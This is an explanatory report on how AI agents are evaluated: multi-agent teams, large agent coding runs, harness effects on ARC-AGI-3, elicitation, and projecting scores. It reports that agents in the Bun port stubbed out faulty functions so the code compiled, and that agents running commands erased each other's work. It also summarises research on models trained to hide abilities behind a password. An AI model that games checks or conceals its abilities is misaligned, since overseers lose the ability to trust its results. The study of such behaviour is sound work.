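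Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. A simple model from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests how discussion can hurt agents that are usually right. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent has a 30% chance of changing to the right answer and a right agent has a 10% chance of changing to a wrong one. If half the agents start right, one round raises the share to 60%. If 80% start right, the share falls to 78%, because more agents can switch away from the right answer and fewer can switch to it. Discussion lowers the share whenever it starts above 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. The model assumes that these chances don't depend on how many other agents are right, which is unlikely in a real debate.

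### When communication can add information

If all the agents have read the same prompt and have no tools, their messages to each other can't contain any information about the answer that wasn't already in the prompt. An ideal reasoner would therefore gain nothing from reading them. Real models can benefit from more computation on the same prompt, but debate is only one way to use it.

Agents need to communicate when they hold different pieces of the evidence. Suppose each of three agents sees one random bit, a 0 or a 1, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. An agent that knows only two of the bits can do no better than a 50–50 guess, so the agents must combine all three to be sure of the answer.

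Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argued that, for a fixed number of reasoning tokens, one agent that makes perfect use of its context wastes less information than a team. They predicted that teams would catch up only when the single agent used its context badly or the team used more compute. On questions that require several linked facts, single agents built on Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models matched or beat teams given the same number of reasoning tokens.

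Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's review of nine published studies supports the same conclusion. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single answer from one model, the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with a method that also sampled several answers. He also ran an experiment with an open model on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, where debate scored 1.5 percentage points below a vote that used as many tokens. In another test, he split the evidence between agents, a condition in which communication should help. Debate beat a vote that used fewer tokens but did worse than random guessing among the four options, so access to the missing evidence doesn't guarantee that agents will use it. The review is a preprint by one author, and neither it nor the work by Tran and Kiela provides much evidence about engineering projects that last for days.

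There is little evidence on how team size affects agents building software. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. Total token use continued to rise as teams grew, so teams of eight did not use the fewest tokens overall. Tokens per agent can fall simply because each agent does a smaller share of the job.

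### A C compiler from sixteen agents

Large engineering runs show what a team of agents can produce at a known price, even when no single agent was run for comparison. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that a team of 16 agents had written a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions for a processor. He wrote that the agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, for just under $20,000.

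The team had no lead agent and shared a code repository. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a folder of current tasks. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. After finishing, the agent merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted the file. Carlini wrote the harness and improved the tests when he saw the agents making mistakes, but they chose their own tasks.

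The agents used existing compiler test suites both to check their work and to divide it up, since each agent could pick a different failing test. This stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because it was one enormous test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 15 of them added almost nothing at that stage.

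Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to divide the task among the agents. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share without any bugs that mattered. If it failed, the agents could move more files to GCC to narrow down the fault. This let each agent look for bugs in different files. The method relied on a finished, trustworthy compiler, and a team building something new wouldn't have an equivalent.

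The result can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But it still calls GCC for one part of the startup code on ordinary PCs, and the programs it compiles run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisation switched off. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and called it "a competent textbook implementation", as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

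### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun is a popular tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. They worked in about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that hand out tasks, with up to 64 agents running at once.

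Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and turned this into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults while seeing only the changes, and another made the corrections. The workflow then grouped about 16,000 compiler errors by file and divided them among the agents to work through.

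Bun's existing test suite was the main verifier. It was written in TypeScript, not Zig, so it could run unchanged on the Rust version and check that it behaved like the old one. On one platform, the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

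Sumner was the only engineer supervising the run, and he mostly corrected the process instead of the code. Within two minutes of the full launch, agents sharing a copy of the repository were running commands that hid or erased each other's unfinished work, so he banned those commands. Later, when told to make the code compile, agents replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders. The code then compiled, but compiling is a much weaker check than passing the test suite, so he had to tighten the reviewers' instructions.

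The run cost about $165,000 at list prices. More than 90% of its roughly 79 billion tokens were cached text that the agents re-read. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. At $150 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, they would have cost $900,000, so the agents cost about 18% as much, not counting Sumner's time.

Nobody tested whether one agent could have done the port with the same number of tokens, but it would certainly have taken longer. If 64 agents had worked throughout the 11 days, one agent working at the same speed would have needed 704 days. A team can therefore be worth using for its speed, even if it accomplishes no more per token.

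Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2–5% faster. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, so he isn't a neutral judge. But Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has run on the port since June 2026, and Willison (2026) confirmed that his copy had the new version number. The port also introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and then broke), and the team has since fixed them all. One of these regressions, which more than a million checks had not caught, made Bun crash on certain text files with an odd number of bytes.

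## Separating elicitation effort from the model's ability

Jarred Sumner worked out a translation guide before his agents began to port Bun, and Nicholas Carlini kept improving the tests while his agents wrote their compiler. Both results depend on human work as well as the model's ability. Testers can't remove all of that work, because a model does nothing until someone gives it a prompt, a budget and some kind of harness. Even a plain harness involves choices. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small grid games, leaves open whether the model sees each position as an image, a grid of symbols, a summary of objects or a list of changes.

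### One gain, two ways to divide it

Suppose a developer releases a new model with a richer harness, and testers run the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses. The figures are invented.

| | Plain harness | Rich harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| New model | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Gain from the model | 10 points | 25 points | |

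The score rises by 40 points from the old model in the plain harness to the new model in the rich one. If the testers change the model first, the model contributes 10 points and the harness 30. If they change the harness first, the harness contributes 15 and the model 25. Both calculations are correct. They differ because 15 points of the gain appear only when the new model and the rich harness are combined, perhaps because the old model can't make good use of the tools. Averaging the two results gives the model 17.5 points and the harness 22.5, but splitting those 15 points equally is only a convention.

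A launch announcement may report only the old model's 20% in the simpler harness and the new model's 60% in the rich one. A reader then can't tell whether the old model would also have reached 60% in the rich harness. Reporting both models' scores in both harnesses at least gives a range for how much of the gain came from the new model. The budget has to be the same in both harnesses, or some of the gain credited to the harness will come from extra compute. Agent teams need an equal-token control for the same reason.

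### Seven controls

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, illustrates several ways to narrow that range. Its games come without instructions, so a player has to find out what the buttons do and what counts as winning.

When every model runs in the same harness, no model can score higher only because its developer built better software around it. But the harness may still suit one model better than another.

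Running one model in several harnesses shows how much its score depends on the harness. It also keeps testers from crediting complicated software that didn't help. ARC Prize reported that one prize-winning entry in its ARC-AGI-3 competition got its best score with all the extra machinery switched off. Some harnesses also change during a run, as the agent adds to its memory or writes new tools. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compared such agents with one that kept refining its play in a fixed harness, to separate the benefit of the changes from the benefit of more work. It found that the changes still helped on ARC-AGI-3.

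Testers should tune the harness on one set of tasks and report results on another. Otherwise the harness may contain the answers. ARC Prize demonstrated this with a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. Tuning on the test tasks inflates scores even when nobody intends it, because the prompt version that scores best out of many does so partly by luck.

Testing on separate tasks doesn't rule out advice that helps with only one kind of task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes harnesses that researchers built around three public games and ARC Prize then tried on the whole public set. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one called Duke. On another game, it scored 0% with and without Duke. The paper concludes that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. But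 neither game is among the three it lists as targets, so the example shows that gains carry over unevenly rather than not at all.

Running a weaker model in the rich harness tests whether the success needed the new model. Claude Opus 5 had a verified score of 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent harness, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that the same model scored 99.95% when it could keep a log of the game and write and run its own programs. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Strands Agents reported its own result on 25 games, the number in the public set, while ARC Prize's verified scores come from hidden games. But if the result holds up, a near-perfect score on the public games with programming tools is no evidence that a newer model is better than Opus 5.

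Running a search without a language model shows how much of a task can be solved by trial and error. ARC Prize ran this control while designing the ARC-AGI-3 games. It aimed for random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though it tolerated lucky wins on the opening levels. In one game, random play solves the first level once in 355 tries. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, random play has a 63% chance of solving a level at least once in 10,000 tries, by the pass@k formula. The scoring therefore also has to penalise wasted moves, as it does in ARC-AGI-3.

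Testers should measure the effect of human hints separately, especially for mathematical results, where an expert may supply a key idea along the way. They can remove the hints one at a time and see where the score drops. They should also do a run without any hints, because if either of two hints is enough, removing only one changes nothing, while removing both might reduce the score to zero.

A record of the hours people spent eliciting each model's ability shows whether the developers worked much harder on the new model than on the old one. Without it, if they tuned one model for 200 hours and the other not at all, readers can mistake the effect of the tuning for a difference in ability.

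### Program search on the first ARC benchmark

Methods that make little or no use of a model have been tested for years on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A 2020 competition on these puzzles drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a brute-force program search.

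A program that solves grid puzzles by search starts from a library of hand-written operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape. It runs sequences of these operations on the example pairs and keeps those that reproduce every example. It then applies one of the remaining sequences to the new grid. A library of 100 operations allows 1 million sequences of three and 100 million of four, so the choice of operations matters a great deal. The examples are an imperfect verifier, because a wrong rule can fit a few pairs by accident.

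The people who wrote the operations supplied most of the knowledge, and the computer did the search. A language model that scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 would therefore have matched a method that used no language model, and its score alone would have provided little evidence about its reasoning.

Small neural networks later raised this baseline. ARC Prize lists CompressARC, which trains only on the puzzle it is solving, at about 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1. It lists the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters, at about 45%. The same two systems scored about 4% and 8% on *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), whose designers tried to make brute force ineffective. Testers therefore have to rerun this control for each new version of a benchmark.

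Search and language models have since become harder to separate. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the main theme of 2025 as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for one puzzle using feedback. Some of these loops run on top of commercial models. Another system, SOAR, trained a language model on records of its own searches, so the search changed the model's own ability. SOAR reached up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without hand-written operations.

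### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for it on the same hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

The benchmark scores each completed level by dividing the number of moves a typical successful human makes by the number the model makes, then squaring the result, up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Reasoning doesn't count as a move, so the scoring doesn't limit how much compute a model can use.

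The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model sees a record of the game and its own earlier replies, which can include notes. It doesn't see the private reasoning behind its earlier moves, and once the record passes 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own system for managing context. For Astra, that system returns the earlier reasoning to the model and replaces old text with a summary (compaction).

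In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
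| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

More spending can't explain the Provider Adapter's higher scores, because it cost less at every setting. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raises the score by 36 to 81 points, depending on the reasoning effort. More reasoning seems to make a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter, though the Provider Adapter's scores may be too close to 100% to show one. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so small differences within a column mean little.

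If Astra did no private reasoning at the setting in the bottom row, the Provider Adapter had none to carry forward, so the 61.5-point gain probably came from keeping summaries of old text or from the format of the conversation.

OpenAI had argued in late July that the Standard harness misrepresented its models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had scored 7.8% on the hidden games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that enabling retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with both features and uses them in its products. It concluded that tests rarely measure a model in isolation and recommended testing with the settings customers use. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported 99.9% as the model's score in *GPT-6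 Astra* and declared the benchmark saturated.

ARC Prize reports both scores and sees them as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, which ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to handle. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

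The 99.9% score measures Astra together with OpenAI's context management. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any developer who uses OpenAI's interface can get this combination. The 62.7% score measures how well Astra plays when it must decide for itself what to write down. Good note-taking is a real skill, but this score also reflects the lack of support that the model had learned to rely on.

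TNW itself first compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, and later corrected this to 62.7% against 7.8%, both in the Standard harness. Switching from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness therefore accounts for 55 of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9%. Sol's score on the hidden games with the Provider Adapter is missing. If it were 38%, as on the public games, switching models with the Provider Adapter would account for 62 points. The 38% is a guess, because the public and hidden games differ in difficulty, and ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which are harder.

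Readers can still make TNW's original mistake. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without mentioning the harness. GPT-6.2 was at 100%, GPT-6 at 99.95% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%. The GPT-6 figure clearly isn't its Standard score. The same list included Opus 5's 30.16%, which dates from July, before ARC Prize announced that it would report results from both harnesses.

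### Which part of the harness made the difference

When a harness drops information, the loss matters on some tasks and not others. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) showed this with short artificial tasks in which the model sees a fact early and needs it later to choose among ten answers. With the full record in view, GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, chose correctly in all 200 runs. When the harness dropped old text, the model was right in only 15 of 200 runs, roughly the rate of random guessing. When it could look the fact up again, it did so and was right in all 200. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same contrast. In ARC-AGI-3, the model works out the rules of each game for itself, so it has nowhere to look them up if the harness drops them.

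Lencevicius then changed the ARC-AGI-3 harness one part at a time, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. One part was a sentence in the Standard harness's prompt that tells the model to include in its reply any information to carry forward.

| When the record gets too long | Prompt asks for notes | Model gets its reasoning back | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop old text (Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
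| Summarise old text | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarise old text | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarise old text (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summarising old text instead of dropping it closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses. Removing the sentence about notes then reopened 43% of the gap, and returning the model's reasoning closed the remaining 57%. These shares depend on the order of the changes. Lencevicius didn't test a harness with both notes and returned reasoning, but if that harness had scored 75, returning the reasoning before removing the sentence would have gained 12 points, or 19% of the gap. Notes and retained reasoning can partly replace each other, so the gain from adding one depends on whether the harness already has the other.

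The measurements are also noisy. Two runs of one game in the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. In another case, a run broke down after scoring 71, and Lencevicius replaced it with one that scored 18. If he had counted the earlier run, the share from returning the reasoning would have been 35% instead of 57%. He also picked games where the Provider Adapter was known to help. The large gain from summaries is suggestive, especially alongside Astra's results without reasoning, but one run per game can't establish exact shares.

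### Expressing elicitation as training compute

Points on one benchmark can't be compared with points on another, so it is hard to say whether a better prompt matters more than a better tool. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same rise in score without it:

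compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the training compute of the improved model, and C′ is the training compute an unimproved model would need to reach the same score. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points on a benchmark, a prompt that adds 7 points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^0.7, or about 5.

Davidson and colleagues surveyed published results on tools, prompting, agent software, methods for choosing among answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. They estimated that most of these techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They ran no new experiments, and their estimates are now dated.

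Compute-equivalent gain makes improvements comparable but doesn't resolve the problem in the two-by-two table. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points, the rich harness's 15-point gain on the old model is equivalent to about 32 times the training compute, and its 30-point gain on the new model is equivalent to 1,000 times. A compute-equivalent gain is therefore specific to a particular model and benchmark. It is also an extrapolation when no model has reached the higher score without the improvement.

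AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) treats elicitation as something to test. In such an experiment, testers change one part of the prompt or harness, compare the two versions on the same practice tasks, and keep the change if the gain is larger than the variation between repeated runs. They then measure the chosen version once on tasks they haven't used. This shows whether the change helped, but not how much ability remains undiscovered.

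### Abilities that sampling misses

Researchers can find out how much ability a test misses by deliberately hiding an ability in a model. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, using better prompts, fine-tuning, and steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability but steering didn't. When the researchers used a more robust method to hide the ability on programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it. They recommended fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

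Extra sampling can fail to reveal a hidden ability because it draws repeatedly from the model's existing behaviour. If the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of using the ability on each attempt, a million attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. If fine-tuning on a few hundred worked examples raises the chance per attempt to one in two, the ability will probably show up within a handful of attempts. A curve of success against the number of attempts could therefore be flat at zero before fine-tuning and give no sign of what the model could do afterwards.

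Fine-tuning can teach a model a new ability as well as bring out one it already has. To tell these apart, testers can use few examples, test on problems unlike them, and give the same training to a similar model known to lack the ability. If only the first model improves, it probably had the ability already. Deliberately hidden abilities are especially useful for this research because the researchers know in advance what the model can do. Ordinary untapped abilities may be easier to find because nobody has trained the model to conceal them, or harder because nobody knows how strong they are.

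If training is cheap, whether it reveals an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one matters less to someone assessing what other people might do with the model. Needing a few hundred examples to make a failing model succeed is a small obstacle, whichever explanation is right.

### Whether the harness should count

One position is that the harness is part of the system and its contribution should count. Nobody uses a model without one, and a test that removes features the model learned to depend on measures performance no customer will see. The boundary between model and harness also shifts over time. *ARC-AGI-3* itself expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside models, as happened with written step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting method and later became part of o1. Models also increasingly write their own tools, which are hard to count as human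 help. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze game, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols.

The opposing position is that a model should get credit only for what it can do in a harness shared by all models. People can build their own understanding of a task into a harness, and the score then measures their work. ARC Prize compares the model to a person who arrives at its testing centre without preparation, strategies or tools. On this view, the programs Astra wrote in PRO-LONG are impressive, but ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools because the people in the human tests could not run code.

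A common harness is an imperfect control because any design favors some models over others. Part of the dispute over Sol was whether ARC Prize had tested it through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, acknowledged a possible "parity issue". He proposed excluding harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, and allowing general settings that are open to every customer if testers report the settings and the cost.

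That rule handles the clearest cases well. Retained reasoning and compaction pass because OpenAI built them for long tasks of all kinds, while the harness that replays human moves fails. Strands Agents' result falls in between because the harness is a general product, but the published code adapts it to the games' format and builds on PRO-LONG, which other researchers designed around ARC-AGI-3. Running the same set-up on an unrelated benchmark, without further tuning, would show how much of the gain comes from general tools rather than preparation for these games.

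## Estimating results at budgets nobody has run

Controlling for elicitation multiplies the number of runs, because testers have to try each model in several harnesses and at several budgets. McFadyen and colleagues needed almost 24,000 runs to test six models in one harness, with caps of 30 million tokens or less. Larger budgets soon become unaffordable. One 19-day run on MirrorCode cost $2,600, and five runs at that price on each of 100 tasks would cost $1.3 million per model. Some testers also said, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they were getting far less time with new models before release.

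Noam Brown wants curves to replace single scores, and he wants the frameworks that developers use for safety decisions to account for realistic high-compute use. If nobody can afford to test at such budgets, someone has to project the upper part of the curve from cheaper runs. Tommaso Cerruti's *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* argued for this kind of projection in May 2026. A model that looks safe under a small test budget may not be safe against an attacker who spends far more, so Cerruti wants testers to assess risk at several levels of attacker effort and to state the conditions behind every safety claim. For a projected score, those conditions include the harness, the range of budgets tested and the uncertainty.

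### A line through two points

Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks at 1 million tokens and 50% at 10 million. If each tenfold increase keeps adding 10 percentage points, the score at budget *B* is

S(B) = 50 + 10 · log₁₀(B / 10 million)

This gives 60% at 100 million tokens and 70% at 1 billion.

Even if the line continues, the projection is less certain than the scores it comes from. The projected 60% is twice the second score minus the first, which doubles any error in the second. If both scores come from the same 100 runs, one per task, the 95% interval around 60% is about 47% to 73%. If the tester makes separate runs at each budget, the interval is about 38% to 82%. More runs narrow these intervals but don't make the line more likely to continue.

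The table shows two invented benchmarks of 100 tasks each. Both include 50 short exercises. The other 50 tasks are engineering projects in one benchmark and research problems in the other. For simplicity, we assume the agent always solves a task once it has enough tokens and never before.

| Tokens the agent needs | Exercises and projects | Exercises and research problems |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 million | 40 tasks | 40 tasks |
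| 1–10 million | 10 tasks | 10 tasks |
| 10–100 million | 35 tasks | 2 tasks |
| More than 100 million, or never solved | 15 tasks | 48 tasks |
| **Score at 100 million** | **85%** | **52%** |

Scores on both benchmarks are 40% at 1 million tokens and 50% at 10 million, so the line predicts 60% for both at 100 million. No number of runs at 10 million tokens would reveal how the two benchmarks differ at the larger budget, but examining the tasks might. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a tester who finds that 35 of the unsolved tasks are projects that would each take a person a day has some reason to expect a steep rise. Testers can't make this estimate for unsolved research problems, because nobody knows how long a person would take to solve them.

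### How separate tasks add up to a straight line

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a 2026 ICML paper by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, starts from the observation that when agents make long serial runs, their average success rates rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the token budget. It then examines individual tasks in two agent evaluations. The number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies little between runs on a logarithmic scale, so its chance of success on that task goes from low to high over a narrow range of budgets.

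An average score can rise in a straight line when many individual tasks switch from failure to success at different budgets. If 10 of 100 tasks switch between 1 and 10 million tokens, and another 10 between 10 and 100 million, the average rises by 10 points in each range. The slope of the line is the share of tasks that switch in each tenfold range, so it depends on which tasks the benchmark's designers included as well as on the model. The line bends if more or fewer tasks switch in the next range. Repeated attempts at problems of mixed difficulty produce smooth averages in a similar way.

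*EdgeBench* (2026), a study of agents learning from realistic environments, also found that smooth averages hide uneven progress on individual tasks. Average progress followed an S-curve on a logarithmic time axis, and the fit improved as the researchers included more tasks. The paper argues mathematically that the average forms a single S-curve when the tasks' midpoints and speeds are similar enough. A long straight line would require midpoints spread evenly over a wide range.

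Scores at two budgets can't distinguish a straight line from an S-curve, or show where an S-curve levels off. Suppose a system scores 40% at one budget and 50% at ten times that budget. For the next tenfold increase, a straight line and an S-curve that levels off at 100% both give 60%, while an S-curve that levels off at 60% gives about 56%. One tenfold increase later, the straight line gives 70% and the curve with the 60% ceiling gives about 58%. The choice of ceiling therefore matters more as the projection gets longer, and results at small budgets give little information about it.

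### The random walk

Jorgensen and colleagues use a random-walk model to motivate treating each task's curve as a sigmoid, or S-curve. In the simplest version of such a model, an agent starts some distance from a solution. It moves closer on average with each turn, but its progress varies widely by chance, and some turns move it farther away. The run succeeds when the agent first reaches the solution.

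Suppose the agent gains 1 unit per turn on average, with a standard deviation of 2 units. It then needs an average of 25 turns to cover 25 units, with a standard deviation of 10 turns (40% of the mean), and an average of 400 turns to cover 400 units, with a standard deviation of 40 turns (10% of the mean). Good and bad turns average out more over a longer task, so the number of turns needed varies less relative to its mean. If each turn uses about the same number of tokens, the switch from failure to success is also narrower on a logarithmic token axis.

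A sigmoid replaces the exact mathematics of the walk with three numbers per task:

pᵢ(t) = cᵢ / (1 + exp(−(log t − mᵢ) / sᵢ))

Here pᵢ(t) is the chance of solving task *i* within *t* tokens, mᵢ is the midpoint of the switch on the logarithmic scale, sᵢ is its width and cᵢ is the highest success rate the agent can reach. cᵢ is 1 if every run would eventually succeed, and lower if the agent tends to get further from the solution. In the random walk, an agent that loses 0.1 units per turn on average would still cover a distance of 25 units in about 29% of runs, through early luck, but the rest would never succeed.

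In the account by Jorgensen and colleagues, serial scaling differs from parallel scaling because longer runs take an agent from likely failure to likely success over a narrow range of budgets. If independent attempts each have the same chance of success, raising the chance of at least one success from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts. In the 400-unit random walk, the same increase takes only about 30% more turns. Repeating short runs also can't replace a run that is long enough. An agent stopped after 200 turns on that task would almost never succeed, so ten such runs would almost certainly all fail, while a single run of 500 turns would succeed about 99% of the time. A tester who uses repeated short runs to predict the results of long ones is therefore using a curve with the wrong shape.

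### What cheap runs can predict

Jorgensen and colleagues report that 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion tokens in total. The smaller test used at most 20 million tokens if it had 20 runs in total, or at most 2.1 billion if it had 20 runs per task, which is still less than a tenth of the full evaluation's budget.

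The method treats a run that stops at the limit as censored, which in statistics means that the measurement ended before the event happened. The tester knows only that the run needed more than 1 million tokens or would never have succeeded. In the sigmoid model, each such run contributes a probability of 1 − pᵢ(1 million) to the fit. Because the fit is Bayesian, it combines these results with prior assumptions about the shape of the curves. For example, if older models switched from failing to succeeding on a task at about 3 million tokens and the new model solves it at 400,000 in several runs, the new model has probably improved, even though no run came near 50 million.

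Ranking two generations of models is easier than predicting a score at 50 million tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues found that new models solve new tasks, which are hard to predict from limited data and older models, and concluded that evaluators will need to keep increasing serial compute. AISI, where some of this work was done, still lists how to estimate high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing.

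### Forecasting outputs too rare to observe

Projecting results is a different problem when the extra compute goes into many separate queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to forecast whether a harmful output that had not appeared in a few hundred queries would appear in tens of thousands. They used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

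The method estimates each query's elicitation probability, meaning the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour in question. A query that failed once might have a 1% chance of succeeding or a one-in-a-billion chance, and this difference carries information that a list of failures lacks. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high:

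log(1/n) = a · Q(n) + b

Q(n) is the score that one query in *n* exceeds, and *a* and *b* are the fitted constants. Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the best query's probability by the same factor. For example, if the best query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the best in 1,000 has 10⁻³, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The best query in 10,000 should then have a probability of 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, and the best in 100,000 about 2%.

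The forecast depends on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the later ones, and on the highest scores already following the pattern that the theory predicts for extreme values. The tester also has to measure very small probabilities. This takes little compute for one exact sentence, because the model's token probabilities give the answer without sampling, but much more for any correct answer in any wording. In that experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries.

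They compared their forecasts for harmful chemical and biological instructions with those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the later queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
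| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value method is clearly better than the bell curve, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of its forecasts fell within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of more than 3,000. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Errors were much smaller, about 0.17 powers of ten or a factor of 1.5, when Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to forecast the chance of generally correct instructions.

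They forecast results for up to 1,000 times as many queries, but did not test what happens when the kind of query changes, as it would if an attacker learned from failures. The method also forecasts the best result from many separate queries, so it does not predict what one agent would do in a longer run.

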